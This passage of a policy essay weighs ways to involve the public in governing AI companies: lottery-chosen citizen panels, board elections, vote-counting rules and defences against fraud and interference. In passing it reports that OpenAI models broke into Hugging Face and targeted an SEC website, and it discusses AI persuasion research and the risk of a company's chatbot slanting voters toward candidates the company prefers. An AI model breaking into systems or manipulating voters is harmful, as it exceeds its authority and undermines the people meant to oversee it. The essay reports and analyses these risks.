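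They divided the money among 77 organisations, in amounts from €40,000 to €1.6 million. The largest grant went to a nature conservation group. The Momentum Institut, a left-leaning think tank that favours taxing wealth, also received a large one. Engelhorn campaigns for the same cause, so a sceptic could ask how far the choice of experts or volunteers shaped the result.

The Guter Rat shows that a donor can hand real authority to a group chosen largely by lot, and that the group can complete its task. The OpenAI Foundation's board could simply decide to do the same with part of its grant budget. Control of a company is a harder test, because a director appointed by such a group would go on making decisions for years, whereas the Austrian group made one set of decisions and disbanded, and a poor grant would have wasted some money.

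### Naming directors

In the strongest version, a panel would fill a board seat. A recruiter would find perhaps five qualified candidates, and the panel would interview them, hear from people who had worked with them, and choose one. Governors of English hospitals do something similar, but organisers would draw a new panel each time, so nobody could win over its members in advance. For five centuries, Venice chose its doge through alternating rounds of lots and votes, partly so that rival families could not tell whom to bribe.

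A new panel could also decide whether a director deserved another term. Nobody could vote out the panel's members, but the director would face a new group of citizens every few years, which partly addresses the complaint about accountability. Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms, so a public trustee there would need either a new panel every year or a longer term than the other trustees.

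A group that meets for six weekends cannot easily hold a legal right to name directors, or the special share that might carry that right. A permanent organisation would have to hold the right, run the draw and hire the recruiter. People would then have reason to compete for control of that organisation, and someone would have to choose its board too. The OpenAI Foundation could avoid the need for a separate organisation by running the panel itself, though its directors would need to be free to reject the panel's choice, just as they would with the winner of an election.

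### Confirming directors

A panel could instead approve or reject candidates whom the sitting board or trustees had chosen. Insiders would still do the recruiting, but they would have to pick someone who could explain to 100 citizens why he or she should oversee an AI company. The process would take one or two weekends instead of six. It would also fit directors' legal duties more easily, since the board would never have to appoint someone it thought unfit.

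The weakness of this design is that citizens could choose only among candidates picked by insiders. A board that disliked the panel's rejection of a candidate could also leave the seat empty. One of the trust's four seats on Anthropic's board went unfilled for months in 2026, even though no citizen panel was involved. Letting the panel name a director itself after a deadline would prevent long vacancies.

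A candidate's skill at a public hearing is only a limited guide to how he or she will behave in private board meetings. But citizens could ask about matters that a nominating committee of colleagues may prefer to avoid, such as the candidate's investments, friendships with executives, and willingness to vote against a release.

### Questions the board must answer

The weakest way to link a citizens' panel to the board would leave appointments unchanged but entitle the panel to a reply. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent system of this kind since 2019. A council of 24 citizens chosen by lot picks subjects for larger assemblies, and the regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them. An AI company could promise its panel a written answer from the board within, say, 60 days.

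*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that assemblies are good at setting out values and acceptable risks beforehand, and at judging afterwards whether an institution acted properly. It argues that they are poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. A panel of citizens could therefore ask the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee which risks would make it halt a release, and a later panel could ask why it had allowed a particular release.

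People outside the panel could also take part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a Seoul district where 50 randomly chosen residents deliberated on climate policy while others sent in opinions online, which AI software summarised for the 50. The summaries would need checking, but this method lets thousands of people suggest questions without having to attend.

Farrell's objection still applies, because a board could reply politely and change nothing. But at OpenAI, the attorneys general could investigate a written answer that turned out to be false or empty.

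## What would go wrong in an election for an AI company's board, and can the rules prevent it?

The organisers of a 100-person citizens' panel can bring everyone to one hotel, check their identities and give them the same briefing, but nobody can do that for millions of voters. If the OpenAI Foundation decided to fill three board seats by public vote, it would have to decide who may vote, check that each voter is a real person, choose a counting method that an organised minority could not exploit, police the campaign, screen the candidates and protect the secrets the winners would learn.

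### Who gets a vote

The company's users are the easiest electorate to reach. Sam Altman said in late September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). The app could show each of them a ballot. But a user vote would leave out everyone who has never opened the app, including many people whose jobs it may change. It would also leave out people in China and Russia, where OpenAI does not offer the service.

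A user vote at Anthropic would be even stranger. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public, without separating consumers from businesses. One vote per customer might give a bank the same say as a student, and give no say to the bank's employees who use Claude all day.

Limiting the vote to ChatGPT's paying subscribers, who number more than 100 million, would simplify the checks, since most of them have paid by card. But the Plus plan costs $20 a month, so OpenAI would in effect be selling votes to people who could afford them.

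American states already keep voter rolls, though there is no national one. An American electorate would leave out about 96% of the people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit. No list exists for a worldwide electorate, and the World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity.

The best available rule is probably to let anyone aged 16 or over register, whether or not they use the product, and to give each large region of the world its own seat. Without regional seats, the few countries with the most registered voters could win every seat. With them, a vote would count for more in regions with fewer voters, as it did when ICANN's African director won with 67 votes. With only three public seats, some regions would also have to share a seat or wait their turn.

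### One person, one vote

Someone who can register thousands of times can win almost any online election. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. The usual defence is to ask for a state document, a phone number or a payment card. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for managing AI agents that deal with one another, notes that phone and card numbers are hard to collect in large quantities because they rest on identity checks of their own. But some people have several phone numbers, and many poor people have no card. Collecting documents would create a file of millions of voters' identities, which would attract thieves and any government that wants to know its citizens' politics.

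World, a company Altman co-founded, tries to verify that people are unique humans without using documents. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises and creates a permanent record, and the person can later prove their uniqueness to a website without giving a name. By spring 2026 about 18 million people had scanned their irises, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. That number equals 1.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Regulators in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea had banned the company or taken action against it.

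World is also scaling back. In June, Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reported that the firm behind it had laid off staff and planned to shrink in most countries and concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Even if World covered every voter, it would be an awkward choice for OpenAI, because a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive would decide who could vote for the board that can dismiss him.

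Governments offer another route. European Union law requires every member state to provide a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official credentials, by the end of 2026. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a technical standard from November 2025 that lets someone reveal one fact from a signed credential and hide the rest. With it, an election organiser could learn that a voter is over 16 without learning the voter's name.

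If the name is hidden, the organiser still needs a way to detect when the same person registers twice. One solution is for the phone to compute a code from a secret in the credential and the name of the election. The same person always produces the same code for that election, so a second registration fails. The code does not reveal who the person is or match the codes the phone produces for other purposes. The 2025 standard does not do this by itself, so the organiser would need extra software that wallets may not support. None of this would stop a government from issuing credentials to citizens who do not exist.

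Real people can also sell their votes. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a credential like World's protects a system only if nobody can resell it, share it or have automated agents generate it. World already lets users attach their proof to AI agents that act for them at banks (The Indian Express, *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents*, 2026), and an agent with similar permission could also vote.

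Buying votes might not cost much. Matt Moynahan, who runs the security company GetReal, described World's users as "signing up for $40 in tokens". At $40 each, 3 million votes would cost $120 million, slightly more than one day of OpenAI's revenue at its current $10 billion a quarter. Estonia, which holds national elections partly online, reduces the incentive to buy votes by letting people vote again and counting only the last vote. This fails if the buyer keeps the seller's credential.

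An organiser's least bad choice is to accept several kinds of proof, including government wallets, a document check by an outside firm that then deletes the document, and a code sent by post. An independent body would run the voter roll. At ICANN's cost per vote in 2000, 12 million votes would cost about $123 million.

### Counting the votes

If 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users voted, a turnout about three times the best that Facebook achieved, they would cast 12 million votes. In a race with five candidates for one seat, an organised group of 3 million people, or 0.25% of users, could back one candidate. If the other 9 million voters split evenly among the remaining four, each of those candidates would get 2.25 million votes. The group's candidate would win by 750,000 votes, although three in four voters wanted someone else. With that even split, a group of just over 2.4 million would be enough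 to win.

A government, a federation of trade unions or a very popular streamer could plausibly turn out 3 million people. So could OpenAI's most enthusiastic customers, since 3 million is only 3% of its paying subscribers.

A minimum turnout might protect the election, but Facebook's 30% rule would require 360 million votes here, more than the population of the United States. The target also rises as the product grows. It would have been 270 million earlier in 2026, when OpenAI was reporting 900 million weekly users. Even with a 1% minimum, the 2.25 million supporters of a candidate who expected to lose could cancel the election by not voting.

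Ranked ballots like Wikimedia's, which transfer an eliminated candidate's votes, work better. Suppose the 9 million voters all rank the group's candidate last. When the first rival is eliminated, that rival's 2.25 million ballots divide evenly among the other three, lifting each to 3 million, level with the group's candidate. The group's candidate then loses either in the tie-break or in the next round, when the two remaining rivals have 4.5 million votes each.

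The result depends on voters ranking more than one candidate. If each voter marks only one, no ballots transfer and the group wins as before.

The voting rule matters even more when three seats are open at once. If each voter can mark three names, and the 9 million spread their votes evenly over 12 candidates, the group can elect its whole slate. A proportional count like Wikimedia's instead guarantees a seat to any candidate with just over a quarter of the votes.

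| Counting rule | What 3 million organised votes win | What the group needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One seat, most votes wins | The seat | Just over 2.4 million votes |
| One seat, ranked ballots | Nothing, if other voters rank its candidate last | More than 6 million, including later preferences |
| Three seats, each voter marks three names | All three seats | Just over 2.4 million |
| Three seats, ranked and proportional | One seat at most | Just over 3 million for one seat, just over 6 million for two |

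Ranked ballots suit a single seat, and proportional counting suits several. But proportional counting lets an organised quarter of the voters elect a director whom the rest may detest. Ranked ballots are also harder for voters, who must know something about several candidates. Regional seats make capture easier. If three regions each cast 4 million votes, a group could win a five-way race in one of them with just over 800,000 votes, unless the ballots were ranked.

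The organisers should also close the roll before nominations open, so that nobody can sign up new voters to support a particular candidate. The Sierra Club's members defeated an organised slate in 2004 after weeks of publicity, and an early deadline would not have stopped existing members from doing so. But it would shut out people who heard about the election only once the contest became interesting. The ballot should not let voters choose a whole recommended slate by ticking one box, as the National Trust's does.

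### Campaign money

American campaign finance law covers elections to public office, so it would not limit spending on a seat on a private foundation's board. The organisers would have to write their own limits and could enforce them only against people who had agreed to them, mainly the candidates. Disqualification is the obvious penalty, but opponents could get a candidate disqualified by breaking the rules on the candidate's behalf.

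A spending cap, equal grants from the Foundation and prompt publication of donations would still help. A cap favours people who are already famous, because they need to spend less to get attention. Grants would partly offset this, though the Foundation would then be funding campaigns against its own directors and might be tempted to keep the grants small.

### Persuasion by AI systems

Limits on campaign money do less when software can talk with every voter for almost nothing. The best evidence of how well such conversations persuade people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first posted in June 2026 and since revised. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people.

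In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, usually for about 14 minutes, with either a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a topic unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

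The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours, with a £1,000 prize for the best performer. The AI systems still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary people. No individual human did better than the AI average.

Speed seems to explain most of the AI systems' lead over human debaters. The systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to human length and speed, the systems' lead over debaters who had practised against them disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims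 were false.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers with professional fundraising experience raised 6.6 pence more per person, and the AI system raised 21.3 pence more.

The effects on opinion faded, however. The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The extra willingness to donate had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether AI can change how someone votes.

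Some of these findings are still worrying for a board election. The AI systems' advantage was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), and few voters would know anything about candidates for the OpenAI Foundation. The fading of the persuasive effect offers little protection, because a campaign needs to persuade people only until they vote, and the winner then serves for years. In the five-way race above, the result would change if just over 375,000 voters, about 3% of those taking part, switched from the leader to one rival.

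Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that when both sides have the best AI systems, power can pass to the supplier, who decides which positions the models will argue for. In an election for OpenAI's board, the supplier would be the company that the winner supervises. Voters would ask ChatGPT whom to choose, and it might describe a candidate who wanted slower releases as inexperienced and one friendlier to the company as pragmatic, even if nobody at OpenAI intended it. OpenAI also sells advertising in ChatGPT, a business that passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks of starting.

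The organisers could require that, during the campaign, OpenAI's products show no election material except the candidates' own statements, at equal length and in random order, and carry no election advertising. Outside testers would check compliance by putting thousands of questions to the products in many languages. Voters would lose a useful source of explanation, however. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI systems could leave citizens better informed, and that cheap persuasion might help poorer campaigns compete. The rule would also not bind Google's chatbot or anyone running a freely available model, and OpenAI's rivals have an interest in who sits on its board.

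### Screening the candidates

Whoever controls the shortlist can settle the result before anyone votes, as Wikimedia's editors found when the board struck two names from the 2025 ballot. Checking candidates before the vote can spare the board from having to overrule the voters later, but it also lets the board choose the voters' options. Wikimedia's revised rules, as The Wikipedian quotes them, let the board consider "subjective criteria like a candidate's judgment". One of the removed candidates told The Signpost that the Foundation had asked him not to publish its reasons.

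An outside panel, perhaps of retired judges, would screen candidates better. Before the vote, it would check them against conditions published before nominations opened, and exclude someone only for a listed fact, such as lying on the application or refusing to give up a conflicting job. It would give its reasons in writing, and the candidate could publish them. Candidates without a committee's support could get on the ballot by collecting endorsements. ICANN's requirement of 2% of active members would mean 240,000 signatures from a roll of 12 million, so a fixed number such as 10,000, from several countries, would be fairer.

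If the grounds for exclusion are narrow, embarrassing candidates will sometimes get on the ballot. Even objective conditions can be unfair. A fraud conviction in an authoritarian country may be a punishment for dissent, and the panel would have to investigate whether it was. According to The Signpost, Wikimedia's board proposed in July 2026 that candidates be fluent in English, among other conditions. That is convenient for a board that works in English, but the same rule at a body that serves humanity would exclude most of the people it serves. Hiring interpreters would be a small expense compared with excluding them.

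*Conflicts of interest.* A public director should not work for an AI developer or own shares in one. The Sanders bill's five-year ban on industry jobs after leaving could also apply. These conditions would discourage many people who understand the technology, because AI companies pay them in shares. Letting candidates keep their shares until they win would discourage fewer of these people.

*Security clearance.* Only the federal government can grant a US security clearance, and it generally grants them only to citizens. Its rules for contractors that handle classified work require the chair of the board to have a clearance, but let the board formally exclude other directors from the classified material. Requiring every candidate to have a clearance would give the government a veto over who could run and bar nearly all foreigners. Excluding uncleared directors is the better rule, but it would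 keep a public director without a clearance from overseeing military contracts, which many voters might care about most.

### Secrets and emergencies

An elected director, such as a teacher in Lagos, may be asleep when hackers steal a model's files. The board needs a rule that lets it act without any director it cannot reach within a few hours, provided it sends that director a full record the next day. To stop a majority from inventing emergencies, the rules could let the public director refer suspicious cases to an outside reviewer. They should also put a public director on every committee that can decide whether to release a model, since a majority can easily move business out of the full board, as happened at Nicholas Biddle's bank.

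Secrets are harder to keep during a campaign than during an emergency. A public director of Anthropic who had persuaded the board to delay a dangerous model would want to tell voters before the next election, but securities rules and the duty of confidentiality would usually forbid it.

One remedy is for the company to publish the board's safety votes after six months, with each public director's vote and a short reason for it. Incumbents could then campaign on their records. But competitors would read them too, and directors might speak less frankly in meetings they expected to see summarised. Votes from the six months before an election would still be secret on election day.

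If the company is publicly listed, investors could also profit by influencing the election. Someone could bet on a fall in Anthropic's share price and then fund a candidate who promised to halt releases. Rules could make large donors disclose their trading positions, but only if candidates agreed to refuse money from anyone who did not.

### Foreign interference

Foreign governments might want a director who would slow down a leading American developer, or one who would pass on what its security staff had found. In a worldwide election, a voter in Shanghai has the same right to take part as a voter in Ohio, and the organisers can object only if a government tells her how to vote, which is hard to detect. When Japan's telecommunications ministry backed the registration drive for ICANN's election in 2000, even the independent researchers found it difficult to call it cheating. Hackenburg and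 colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public.

A limit on votes from any one country would reduce the reward for a national campaign, but votes in large countries would count for less. American intelligence agencies could warn the organisers about particular campaigns, but an agency could also use a warning to damage a candidate its government disliked. The organisers should therefore accept only warnings backed by evidence they can publish, though this would mean rejecting some true ones.

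The voting system would be a target too. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and that its agents had targeted a website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An outside organisation should run the election on servers that OpenAI does not supply. It could give each voter a code for checking that their encrypted ballot is on a public list. Anyone could use the list to verify the total. Few voters would check their ballots, and a hacked phone could still change a vote before encrypting it.

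As a precaution, the company can withhold a model's files from the whole board with almost no downside, because no director needs a copy.

### Four designs compared

The four designs are direct election of perhaps three of eleven directors, indirect election through a council like the governors of English hospital trusts, appointment by elected officials, and confirmation of the board's own candidates by a panel chosen by lot.

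The table scores each design from 0 (the problem remains serious) to 2 (the rules mostly deal with it), assuming the organisers have adopted the rules above. The scores are judgments, and adding them up would mislead because the problems are not equally important. The panel scores well on security largely because the public cannot put forward a candidate whom insiders dislike. Public appointment avoids the need to check voters because one government makes the choice.

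| Problem | Direct election of a minority | Indirect election | Public appointment | Confirmation by a panel chosen by lot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Including the people affected | 1: anyone can register, few will | 1: same | 0: one country's voters, through officials | 1: can include non-users, but most people decline |
| Proving who the voters are | 0: no worldwide method exists | 0: same | 2: relies on existing public elections | 2: organisers meet all 100 people |
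| Capture by an organised group | 1: proportional counting limits a group to roughly its share | 1: more seats to win, but probably lower turnout | 0: a governing party could fill every seat | 2: nobody can recruit members in advance |
| Money and AI persuasion | 0: reaches every voter cheaply | 1: directors do not campaign, council members do | 1: donors can lobby officials | 2: members question candidates in person |
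| Control of the shortlist | 1: endorsements can add names | 2: the council does its own search | 1: officials choose, with public scrutiny | 0: insiders choose whom the panel sees |
| Secrets and urgent decisions | 1: incumbents have reason to talk | 2: directors have no voters to brief | 1: officials may expect private reports | 2: directors have no campaign to run |
| Foreign interference | 0: a cheap target with weak defences | 1: a hostile group must also win over the council | 2: security services can check appointees | 1: few people to protect, but each is worth bribing |
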